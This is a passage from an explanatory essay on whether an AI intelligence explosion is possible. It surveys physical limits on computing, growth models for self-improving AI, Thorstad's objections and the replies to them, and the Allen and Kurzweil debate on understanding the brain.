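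The accelerating expansion of the universe sets a more distant limit, because it will eventually carry most matter out of reach. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman imagine a civilization that sends out self-replicating machines at nearly the speed of light to convert matter into radiation and beam it home. The civilization could collect at most about 3.5 × 10^67 joules. The expansion also fills space with very faint radiation, which keeps the temperature from falling below about 3 × 10^-30 kelvin. Dividing the energy by kT ln 2 at that temperature gives 1.35 × 10^120 bits, the most the civilization could ever process.

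Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law cannot continue for more than 600 years. The figure matches 399 doublings, one every eighteen months, which amount to growth by a factor of about 1.3 × 10^120. This limit does not rule out a singularity in 2045, but it shows how quickly exponential growth uses up even an enormous supply, since 600 years is a short time in the history of a civilization.

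### Forethought's estimates

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how much further AI can progress, measured in effective compute, which counts better software as if it were more computing power. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, calls the paper a rough research note and is not very confident in the method.

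Forethought estimates that better software could add about 12 orders of magnitude. A human brain performs about 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning. Before GPT-6 existed, Forethought assumed that training it would take 10^29 operations. If an operation in the model is as useful as one in the brain, software as efficient as the brain would gain five orders of magnitude. Forethought expects another four to ten from surpassing the brain, because people spend little of their lives on focused study, the data they learn from could be much better, and biology constrains how brains work. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12. Of Forethought's estimates, this one has the least support from physics, since no known law determines how efficiently a program can learn.

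Better chips could improve energy efficiency by about six orders of magnitude. Forethought estimates that today's chips perform about 10^13 operations per joule, counting each addition or multiplication as one operation. An operation that takes two 8-bit numbers and outputs one erases 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. Landauer's limit allows about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule, so the ceiling is about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, though reversible computing could exceed it.

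Going from 10^13 to 3 × 10^19 is an increase of 3 million times, or about 21.5 doublings. At one doubling every two years, this would take 43 years, so chips starting in 2025 would reach the ceiling in 2068. But two years may be too optimistic. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a doubling time of about 2.7 years for the energy efficiency of graphics processors, the chips most used for AI. At that rate, reaching the ceiling would take 58 years.

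Making more chips could add about five orders of magnitude of computing power on Earth. When Forethought was writing, data centers used 1–1.5% of the world's electricity and AI used 10–20% of that, or 0.1–0.3% of the total. Forethought supposes that AI's share could grow a hundredfold, and estimates that solar power on Earth could increase the energy people capture by a factor of 3,000. Together, these increases would give AI 300,000 times as much energy. Capturing all the sun's output in space would multiply this by a billion, for a total of about 14 orders of magnitude.

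Forethought's estimates add up to about 23 orders of magnitude of possible improvement on Earth, or 32 with all the sun's energy, if people put no obstacles in AI's way. The pace depends partly on whether research speeds up as AI improves, and Forethought notes that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before it reaches a physical limit.

### The end of the present chip technology

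In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review of forecasts of very rapid economic growth from AI, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) complain that people who object on the basis of physical limits rarely calculate how much growth those limits would prevent. The ultimate limits would prevent hardly any growth this century, but the limits of particular technologies are much closer.

Ho and colleagues estimate how efficient chips can become with CMOS, the present technology. They start from Landauer's limit and add the further energy that a working chip must use. To hold a bit reliably, a transistor needs 10 to 100 times the Landauer limit. Multiplying two 4-bit numbers involves switching somewhere between 30 and 3,000 transistors, compared with the 10 erasures in Forethought's estimate for 8-bit numbers. The chip must also charge the wires between the transistors, which in modern chips probably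 takes more energy than the switching itself.

Combining the ranges for all these quantities gives an estimated efficiency ceiling about 200 times that of the H100, a leading AI chip when the estimate was made. The uncertainty is about a factor of five in either direction. Reaching the ceiling from 2023 levels would take 7.7 doublings, which would happen around 2038 if efficiency doubled every two years, or around 2044 if it doubled every 2.7 years. The estimate leaves out reversible, optical and analog computing, any of which might exceed this ceiling.

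*Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) argues that engineering limits matter more than fundamental ones. It describes the upper bounds derived by Lloyd and by Krauss and Starkman as too loose to constrain practical computers. The semiconductor industry's roadmap at the time projected that Moore's law would last only another 10 to 20 years.

Some engineering limits have already taken effect. For decades, smaller transistors used proportionally less power, so manufacturers could pack them more densely and run them faster without overheating the chip. This stopped being true in the early 2000s. The industry had expected processors to reach 10 billion cycles per second, but in 2004 Intel canceled one designed for 4 billion because it would have needed awkward cooling. Manufacturers switched to running several slower processors side by side. Even then, a chip may have more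 transistors than it can safely use at once, so some have to stay idle.

Wires are another obstacle. A signal can no longer cross the whole chip in one clock cycle. Markov reports that 50–80% of the logic gates in high-performance chips only boost signals along the wires.

The speed of light also limits how much parallel computing can help. In t steps, a signal can reach a number of processors that grows as t² on a flat chip, or t³ in a solid block. Each processor can perform at most t steps, so together they perform about t³ steps on a chip or t⁴ in a block. A calculation that takes a trillion steps on one processor therefore needs at least about 10,000 steps on a flat chip and 1,000 in a block, ignoring constant factors. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional molecular computing to take over when flat chips reach their limit. By this argument, the third dimension would make such a calculation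 at most about ten times faster, and only if engineers could stack any number of layers.

But engineers have also got past limits that looked firm. Chipmakers print circuits with laser light. According to a standard formula, light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers could not print details smaller than about 69 nanometers. Chipmakers used that same light to make chips of the 14-nanometer generation, partly by distorting the patterns so that the blurred image came out right.

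Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time for computers' energy efficiency of 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and 2.7 years since then. Efficiency kept growing after the old methods failed, but more slowly, which fits neither a sudden stop nor Kurzweil's acceleration.

### Power, chips and Kurzweil's date

In 2023 AI chips cost much more than the electricity needed to run them. Ho and colleagues note that an H100 sold for about $30,000, while the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000 at American industrial prices. They also suggest that the cost of manufacturing such a chip was approaching the cost of its electricity. High demand and limited competition could explain much of the gap between the manufacturing cost and the selling price. If chips become cheaper, electricity will make up a larger share of the cost of computing.

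The supply of electricity grows slowly because power plants take years to build. In 2025 the International Energy Agency projected that electricity use would more than double between 2024 and 2030 for all data centers, and more than quadruple for those designed for AI. If AI's consumption kept quadrupling every six years, the hundredfold increase that Forethought considers possible would take about twenty years.

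On the curve in Kurzweil's 2001 essay, $1,000 buys about 2 × 10^26 calculations per second around 2049, as much computing as ten billion human brains. If one of his calculations takes as much energy as one of Forethought's operations, such a computer would use 100 gigawatts, even with chips 200 times as efficient as today's. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, running the $1,000 computer for one second would cost almost $3,000.

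Kurzweil's threshold for the singularity, 10^35 calculations per second, is more demanding still. Today's chips would need 10^22 watts to reach it, about 60,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Chips 200 times as efficient would need about 300 times that sunlight. Chips at Landauer's limit would need about 2% of it, which is still more than 150 times as much energy as people now use. Meeting the threshold by 2045 would therefore require either reversible computers or chips close to Landauer's limit and a vast new supply of energy. Kurzweil expects reversible computing and far more solar power, so his forecast is consistent with physics. But it depends on reversible computing, and the latest reversible test chip saves about 30% of the energy.

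Human-level machines need far less computing power than physics allows. Kurzweil estimates that a computer must perform about 10^16 calculations per second to match one brain. At 10^13 operations per joule, this takes about a kilowatt, roughly as much as a microwave oven. If chips became 200 times as efficient, matching all the human brains in the world would take about 50 gigawatts, or about 1.5% of the electricity the world now generates.

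## If intelligence has a ceiling, does the ceiling govern the pace of improvement?

On some definitions, intelligence has a maximum that no agent can exceed. This limits how far machines can improve, but it hardly affects how fast they improve until they come close to the maximum, so it does not by itself rule out an intelligence explosion. Before then, the pace depends on whether each gain makes the next one easier or harder, and researchers disagree about that.

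### Faster machines and more intelligent ones

Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) distinguishes an explosion of computing speed from an explosion of intelligence. Hutter considers the most compelling argument for a singularity to be that of Ray Solomonoff, a founder of AI research. In this argument, people double the speed of computers every two years until machines of equal ability take over the work. The machines need two years for their first doubling. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, after which speed would be infinite. Hutter expects physics to prevent this, but only after computers have become vastly faster.

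Hutter imagines a simulated world whose inhabitants become faster but no cleverer. If they and their surroundings all sped up by the same factor, they would notice nothing except that the world outside seemed to slow down. If only the inhabitants sped up, they would have more time to think about each observation and should make better decisions. But there may be a limit to how much anyone can work out from a fixed amount of information.

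Walsh, adapting an example from Vinge, similarly argues that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017) replies in *The Singularity May Be Near* that nobody has given a dog thousands of years of training. He adds that a 1980s processor is too slow to recognize live speech, but could if it ran faster.

Even if speed is not intelligence, it may matter a great deal for the pace of research. A machine that did a year of a scientist's thinking in a week would make discoveries sooner, even if the scientist would eventually have had the same ideas. It would still have to wait for experiments that take a fixed time.

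### Solved games and the highest possible score

In some games, players can reach a point where further improvement is impossible. Tic-tac-toe, for example, has strategies that never lose. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that checkers ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly, and they built a program that could not lose. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to examine every possible continuation to the end of the game. No computer can do this in practice, so chess programs can keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it.

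Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, extended this idea from games to intelligence in general. They define an agent's intelligence as its average performance across all environments that a computer could simulate:

Υ = Σ 2^(−K) · V

V is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent can expect in a given environment. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The sum runs over all the environments. An agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. It considers every program consistent with its observations so far, gives more weight to shorter ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

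No computer can run AIXI exactly, because it is uncomputable. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, treats AIXI as the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence, which real machines can only approach from below. The report notes that AIXI is the best agent only on average, so a specialized program may do better in a particular environment.

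Hutter writes that a maximum level of intelligence would, at face value, make an intelligence explosion impossible, but he shows that this depends on the scale. Suppose perfect chess has an intelligence of 1 and the best program at time t has an intelligence of t. The best program then reaches the maximum at t = 1 without an explosion. If we convert each score I to 1/(1−I), the best program scores 10 at t = 0.9, 1,000 at t = 0.999 and infinity at t = 1. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a program at 0.999 plays only slightly worse than a perfect one. But he adds that in a competition between nearly perfect agents, a tiny advantage might decide who survives.

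Nobody knows how close human intelligence is to the limit. Hutter doubts that we are close but cannot rule it out. Walsh sees no reason to think that we are near the limit, or that it is far above us. Chess is one case where we were far below it. People had studied the game for centuries before programs showed how much better it could be played.

### Legg's theorem on prediction

An intelligent agent has to predict what will happen next. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proves that no short program can be good at predicting almost everything.

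The theorem concerns endless sequences of 0s and 1s that a program can generate. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions. A predictor sees the beginning of a sequence and guesses the next symbol. It learns the sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. Legg allows predictors unlimited time, memory and data. The proof has three steps:

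1. For every predictor, there is a sequence on which it is always wrong. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and writing the opposite of each guess.
2. That program consists of the predictor and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor.
3. Suppose a predictor can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits. The sequence that defeats it must then be more complex than n bits, so the predictor itself must have a complexity of at least about n bits.

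Legg also shows that such predictors exist for every n and need only slightly more than n bits. The theorem therefore sets no maximum on predictive power, but more powerful predictors have to be more complex.

Beyond a certain power, a formal system cannot prove that any particular program is one of these predictors. Suppose that for some large n, the system contained a proof that a particular program learns every sequence of up to n bits. A short program could search the system's proofs until it found one like this, then print the predictor. The search program would need only fixed instructions and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. It would therefore describe the predictor in far fewer than n bits, which the theorem rules out. Legg estimates that no such proofs exist once n exceeds about 1,000 bits, the information in about 125 characters of text.

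Legg concludes that work on very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental. AI companies already work this way, training large neural networks and then testing what they can do. A machine that redesigned itself would also have to rely on trials, both for Legg's reasons and because of Rice's theorem.

The theorem is less of an obstacle in practice than it sounds, because the sequences behind it are extremely slow to generate. Legg proves that one short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program writes the nth symbol within 2^n steps. A sequence that defeats this predictor must repeatedly exceed that limit. At the 400th symbol, the limit is about 2.6 × 10^120 steps, roughly twice the number of bits that Krauss and Starkman's expanding civilization could ever process. Anyone is unlikely to encounter such sequences in nature. But the short predictor is also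 far too slow to be practical, because it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps, so the difficulty for real machines is finding patterns quickly enough.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s David Wolpert and William Macready proved the no-free-lunch theorems. Roughly, they show that all methods of learning or searching perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. In a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet cited this as proof that there is no such thing as general intelligence.

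Sequences of 0s and 1s show why the theorem is true. Suppose every sequence of 100 symbols is equally likely, and a predictor has seen 99 ones in a row. Only two sequences begin this way, one ending in 1 and the other in 0, so either guess has an even chance of being right. The same is true after any other beginning. A predictor that looks for patterns therefore does no better on average than one that always guesses 0.

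The result depends on giving every sequence the same weight, and almost all sequences have no pattern. Fewer than one in a thousand sequences of a given length have a description more than ten bits shorter than the sequence itself, because there are too few short descriptions. But the world has patterns. The sun rises every day, and an experiment that worked in one laboratory usually works in another. A learner that expects such patterns will do better than one that does not.

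AIXI's optimality depends on an assumption of this kind, since its definition gives more weight to simple environments. Someone who rejects that weighting can reject the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent. But the no-free-lunch theorem does not show that machines will remain less intelligent than people, because it applies equally to human brains, which are also learners.

### A simple equation for growth

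Let I be the intelligence of the best machines, with human level equal to 1, and suppose that the machines do the work of improving themselves. A simple model of their progress is

dI/dt = k · I^p

The constant k sets the initial speed, and p measures how strongly each gain contributes to the next. If p is 0, more intelligent machines make progress no faster than their predecessors, and growth is linear. This is what happens in Naam's model if each machine builds on earlier work. If p is between 0 and 1, growth continues forever, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If p is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and growth is hyperbolic. Solomonoff's argument about speed corresponds to p = 2.

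For every p except 1, the solution is I = (1 + (1 − p)kt)^(1/(1 − p)). The table shows how long machines would take to reach various multiples of the human level if their initial rate of improvement were 10% per year (k = 0.1).

| p | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43 years | 180 years | 612 years |
| 1 | 23 years | 46 years | 69 years |
| 2 | 9 years | 9.9 years | 9.99 years |

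With p = 2, intelligence becomes infinite after ten years. A ceiling K prevents this. The usual way to add one is to multiply the growth rate by (1 − I/K):

dI/dt = k · I^p · (1 − I/K)

When I is 1% of K, the new factor is 0.99, so machines improve 99% as fast as they would without a ceiling. At half of K they improve half as fast, and at K they stop. With p = 1, this gives the S-shaped logistic curve.

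Suppose the ceiling is a million times human intelligence. With p = 1, machines take 69 years to reach 1,000 times the human level, less than four days longer than they would without the ceiling. With p = 2, they reach half the ceiling about an hour after the moment when intelligence would have become infinite without it. The ceiling keeps intelligence finite, but it barely slows improvement until machines get close to it.

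A low ceiling would matter much more. If K were only ten times the human level and p were 1, machines would take 44 years to reach nine times the human level, instead of 22 without a ceiling. A critic who argues that a ceiling will make progress slow therefore has to show that human intelligence is already fairly close to that ceiling. The physical limits of computing don't support this, because today's computers are many orders of magnitude below them.

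This model assumes that p stays the same until machines approach the ceiling, but real growth often slows long before it nears a limit. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve, with p close to 2, to the history of world population. The curve reached infinity on November 13, 2026, when the world had a little over eight billion people. Population growth had slowed since the late 1960s, mainly because people chose to have fewer children, not because the Earth had run out of room.

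### Walsh's diminishing returns and Yampolskiy's reply

Walsh expects something similar to happen to machines. AI systems often improve quickly at first, because researchers begin with the easy gains, but progress then becomes harder. Walsh writes that a machine could improve itself infinitely many times and still never more than double its intelligence, if each improvement is only half as large as the one before.

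If each improvement is half the size of the one before, the total gain approaches twice the first gain. The machine therefore stays below twice its original intelligence if the first improvement adds no more than half of that. For example, gains of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1, which would take a machine from 1 toward 2. A machine whose first improvement doubled its intelligence could approach three times its original level.

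Yampolskiy answers that shrinking gains can also add up to infinity. His example is the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. The terms 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on without end, so the total eventually passes any number. But it grows very slowly, taking 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20. If each term were the gain from one redesign, and each redesign took the same time, this would not be an explosion in any useful sense.

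Yampolskiy's example shows that diminishing returns do not imply a ceiling, but it does not show that growth would be fast. His other reply is more relevant to the pace. As a machine improves, it may also get better at finding improvements, so its returns need not diminish. Walsh doubts this, because being good at a task is different from being good at learning. In 2016 he could point out that people had made all the improvements to deep learning's algorithms. AI has since begun to contribute. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to search for better programs, cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1% by speeding up part of the process.

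### Thorstad's argument

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes a more detailed case against rapid growth. He is willing to assume that machines will reach roughly human intelligence, but doubts that they will then keep improving at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks this claim is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence.

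One of Thorstad's reasons for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the most easily caught fish go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Keeping up Moore's law required 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. He argues that this difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with machines would not remove it.

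Bottlenecks could also slow the improvement of machines. If a tenth of a process cannot go any faster, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast, however much the rest improves. Chip factories, mines and power plants all take time to build.

Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 to 114 billion, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. A 2022 study by Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings and in performance on several other tasks, including weather forecasting.

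These points weaken two well-known arguments for an intelligence explosion. Chalmers assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is that Turing was only somewhat more capable than an average person, yet helped to invent the computer. Thorstad replies that one example from the beginning of a field, when easy discoveries were still available, gives no evidence about whether the pattern will last.

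The philosopher Nick Bostrom models the rate of progress as design effort divided by the difficulty of making further progress. If effort is proportional to intelligence and difficulty is constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom gets hyperbolic growth by assuming that difficulty falls as intelligence rises. He bases this assumption on the claim that roughly constant research effort sustained the past pace of improvement, but research effort rose eighteenfold.

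### Answers to Thorstad

Genewein and colleagues use the same eighteenfold figure to reach a different conclusion. Training more human researchers takes years and costs a lot, but a company with one artificial researcher can run 18 copies within hours by reassigning computers from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. They estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold each year through cheaper hardware, higher spending and better algorithms. At that rate, a little over a year of growth would allow 18 times as many copies at the same cost.

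If chip power doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21 times, and each doubling needed around 14% more research effort than the last. With a fixed number of researchers, this corresponds to p of about 0.8 in the growth equation, so progress slows. But suppose that artificial researchers did all the work, and that doubling chip power doubled their number. The workforce would then grow by 100% with each doubling while the difficulty grew by 14%, and p would be about 1.8. Diminishing returns of the size Thorstad cites would then not prevent hyperbolic growth.

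This calculation leaves out bottlenecks such as building chip factories and testing designs, which extra copies of a researcher cannot do instantly. It also assumes that doubling computing power doubles useful research, which Thorstad's argument about intelligence and computing power calls into question.

That argument depends partly on how we measure intelligence. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 extra points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. A program whose rating rises at a constant rate is therefore improving exponentially if we measure its odds of winning. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure that shows consistent exponential growth, and wrote that nobody had provided a plausible one.

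In 2025, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measured the length of software tasks that AI succeeds at 50% of the time, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. This time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) find that the computing power OpenAI used to develop its models grew at nearly the same rate. But better algorithms also lengthened the time horizon. The researchers estimate that with the same algorithms, ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon only about 2.8 times as long.

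### Can better software sustain an explosion on its own?

Building chips takes years, but a company can put better software into use almost immediately. Some researchers therefore expect the fastest feedback to come from AI systems that improve AI software while the amount of hardware stays the same. Whether this would lead to an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly software research becomes harder.

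Economists often describe research with an equation like this one, where A is the efficiency of the software and R is the research effort:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · R^λ

A larger β means that ideas become harder to find more quickly. λ is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate work or get in each other's way. If AI does all the research, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. The equation then becomes the growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic if λ/β is above 1, and each doubling takes longer than the last if the ratio is below 1.

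In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that past progress in software was consistent with a ratio above 1, so AI research by AI could well accelerate. Later that year, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a model that also includes a limit on how efficient software can become. They guessed there was about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, but only about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

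Whitfill and colleagues cite a less favorable estimate for OpenAI, a ratio of about 0.95. They also cite an estimate that researchers' work accounts for about 67% of the research input and computing power for experiments accounts for the rest. If the supply of computers is fixed, only the researchers' part of that input grows as the software improves, so the relevant number is 0.67 × 0.95, or about 0.64. Because this is well below 1, software alone could not sustain an explosion on these figures.

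The estimates are uncertain, and the boundary between the two kinds of growth is less sharp than it sounds. In the earlier example, where machines start by improving at 10% per year, they reach 1,000 times the human level in about 82 years if p is 0.95 and about 58 years if p is 1.05. One curve eventually becomes infinite and the other doesn't, but that difference matters only much later.

A more important question is whether AI researchers could make up for a shortage of computing power, for example by choosing their experiments more carefully. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this with data from four AI companies. One version of their model indicated that researchers and computing power can largely replace each other, but a version that accounted for the growing size of the most advanced experiments indicated that they cannot. So the same data supported opposite conclusions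 about whether a shortage of computing power would prevent an intelligence explosion.

*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), a newsletter essay from the research group Epoch AI, says that very fast improvement after the automation of AI research is "quite plausible", and that the bottlenecks do not clearly seem strong enough to prevent it. But it adds that even extremely capable AI might need a long time to develop technologies such as molecular machines, and that few people have tried to estimate how long.

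### What happens if computing power grows more slowly?

Whitfill and colleagues also forecast what would happen if software could not improve much without more computing power. They use the research equation above, with R representing only the computing power available for experiments. In the long run, the growth rate of A is then λ/β times the growth rate of R. If computing power grows half as fast, software improves half as fast, and the time horizon also grows half as fast. With human researchers included, the time horizon's growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

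The forecast is based on OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which the growth of computing power slows from about 2028. If the earlier trend continued, AI would be able to complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate in 2029. With the slowdown, it would reach that point in 2033. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years.

To test part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared language models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The relationship between computing power and time horizon was close to what the model predicts, though it flattened somewhat for the largest models. This supports the link between computing power and ability, but the comparison does not test the model's assumption that AI researchers cannot speed up progress without more computing power.

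### Has AI sped up AI research?

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly accelerated its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal measure of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

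On November 29, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of the lab, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

Both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a lab needs more and more research effort to maintain a steady pace, and AI could be supplying much of that effort without making progress any faster. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing a change since October, or he may have overestimated AI's effect. People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a METR trial with tools from early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, but believed it had made them 20% faster. Today's tools are far better, so the result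 is weak evidence of their effect, but it is a reason to prefer measurements to impressions.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure from outside the companies, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. In September 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the highest score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record. Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* reported that this was faster than the earlier trend, at which five points would take about four months. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the score within days.

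Two strong models are too few to show that progress is accelerating. Even if the index keeps rising faster, it will not show why, because companies have been buying more computers while giving AI more of the research.

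## Must people understand the brain before they can build intelligence?

Some critics argue that people cannot build a machine as intelligent as themselves until they understand how the brain produces intelligence. In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that this understanding would come too slowly for a singularity in 2045. The entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that it will never come, because mathematics cannot describe the brain well enough. Engineers have since built very capable AI systems without understanding the brain, which counts against both arguments.

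### The complexity brake

Allen knew the difficulties of brain research well, having founded an institute for it in 2003. In their essay *The Singularity Isn't Near*, he and Greaves argue that faster hardware will not bring about a singularity without much better software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out their argument step by step. They consider three ways to get the software, and think that none of them will succeed by 2045:

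- Scientists could work out in detail how the brain thinks.
- Engineers could duplicate a brain without first understanding it fully.
- AI researchers could create something equivalent to a brain from scratch.

Allen and Greaves base their case mainly on what they call the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialized knowledge to describe it, and their theories become more complicated. In a passage reprinted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), Allen and Greaves write that the brain is "getting harder to understand as we learn more". Progress is also irregular. For example, nobody could have scheduled the discovery that connections between neurons stay stronger after heavy use. They also believe that evolution has shaped every structure in the brain for a particular job, whereas a computer chip contains billions of identical transistors.

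They expect the same problem with duplicating a brain, which they compare to simulating a bird's flight, according to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*. A complete diagram of the bird's anatomy would not be enough, because an engineer would also have to know how the parts work together. Cannon's *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011) replied that scanning technology lets people simulate systems they do not understand.

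Research on small animals gives some support to each side. In 1986 biologists published a wiring diagram of a worm with only 302 neurons, but over the next three decades nobody managed to use it to simulate the worm's full behavior. The diagram showed which neurons were connected, but not how strongly they affected each other. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues had more success with the fruit fly. They simulated its brain of more than 100,000 neurons, using its wiring diagram and a very simple model of each neuron. The simulation correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond when a fly tastes sugar and starts to feed. A scan can therefore reveal a good deal before anyone has a theory of how the whole brain works, though a feeding reflex is much simpler than human thought.

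Allen and Greaves said less about creating intelligence from scratch. They thought AI research was far from its goal and not improving exponentially, and that the complexity brake would slow it too. AI Impacts objects that they give too little evidence to evaluate these claims. Even if progress is slow and the goal is distant, we can't tell whether researchers will reach it by a given date without measuring how fast research is progressing and how far it has to go.

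### Kurzweil's genome argument

Within a week, Kurzweil (2011) replied in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near* and had ignored its arguments. In the chapter of that book that Alan reprints, Kurzweil writes that he expects scientists to create the software by scanning the brain in increasing detail, working out how each region processes information, and programming computers to use the same methods. He writes that they already had effective models of several dozen regions.

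To show that this is manageable, Kurzweil estimates how much information the brain's design contains. The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and takes two bits to record, which makes six billion bits, or roughly 800 million bytes. Much of the genome is repetitive, and Kurzweil thinks compression would reduce it to between 30 and 100 million bytes, of which perhaps two-thirds describe how the brain works. This is less than some computer programs. In 2001, in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he put the useful information in the genome at 23 million bytes. In 2010 he put it at 50 million, and equated the brain's half of that with a million lines of code.

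A mature brain contains far more information than this. Kurzweil puts it at thousands of trillions of bytes, at least a hundred million times as much as the design. He explains that simple rules can produce complicated results when applied repeatedly. For example, the Mandelbrot set, a shape with endlessly fine detail, comes from repeating the formula z² + c. The cerebellum contains more than half of the brain's neurons, but Kurzweil says that a few genes describe its basic pattern, which then repeats billions of times with random variations. Learning turns these random details into useful information.

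The size of the genome is a good argument against the claim that evolution shaped every structure in the brain separately. If the brain has 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, a list of where every connection leads would take up about 460 trillion bytes, because identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits. That is roughly 600,000 times the size of the genome, so the genome cannot specify each connection individually.

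The estimate of 30 to 100 million bytes is less well supported. Kurzweil describes the compression as lossless, meaning the original could be recovered exactly. But the best programs for compressing DNA without loss shrink it by only about a fifth, because the repeated stretches have picked up different mutations. A better argument for his figure is that most of our DNA seems to have no function. In 2014 Chris Rands and colleagues estimated that natural selection preserves about 8% of the human genome, or around 60 million bytes.

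### What the byte count leaves out

The biologist PZ Myers attacked the genome argument in a 2010 post that ran on Gizmodo as *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*. Myers objected that the genome contains instructions for making proteins and for when to make them, not a design for the brain. Those instructions would be useless without a living cell to carry them out, and the brain develops through countless interactions between cells.

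A computer that used the genome as a program would therefore also have to simulate the cell. The physical laws can be written down briefly, but calculating their consequences for every molecule in a growing brain would take impossibly long. Engineers would need a different program that skips most of the chemistry, and they could not tell from the genome how long it would be. Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome. He said scientists would study the brain itself, and he used the genome only as evidence that the brain's design was not hopelessly complicated.

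The count also leaves out everything a person learns. Kurzweil acknowledges this, and says a machine with human-level intelligence would have to be a "learning, chaotic, self-organizing system" rather than a huge collection of rules. Anyone who designed such a machine would still have to educate it.

Even if the design is short, it may be hard to find. An encryption key of 16 bytes is shorter than most people's names and addresses, but a computer that tried a billion billion keys per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. Similarly, someone who had only a picture of the Mandelbrot set might never guess the formula that produces it. Engineers have much better methods than trying every possibility, and they have working brains to study, but we cannot predict from the number of bytes how long the work will take. Myers (2010) made a similar complaint about the date in a second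 post, *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*. Kurzweil expected scientists to understand the brain's basic principles within two decades, and Myers thought he had given no reason for this except a vague appeal to exponential growth.

### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

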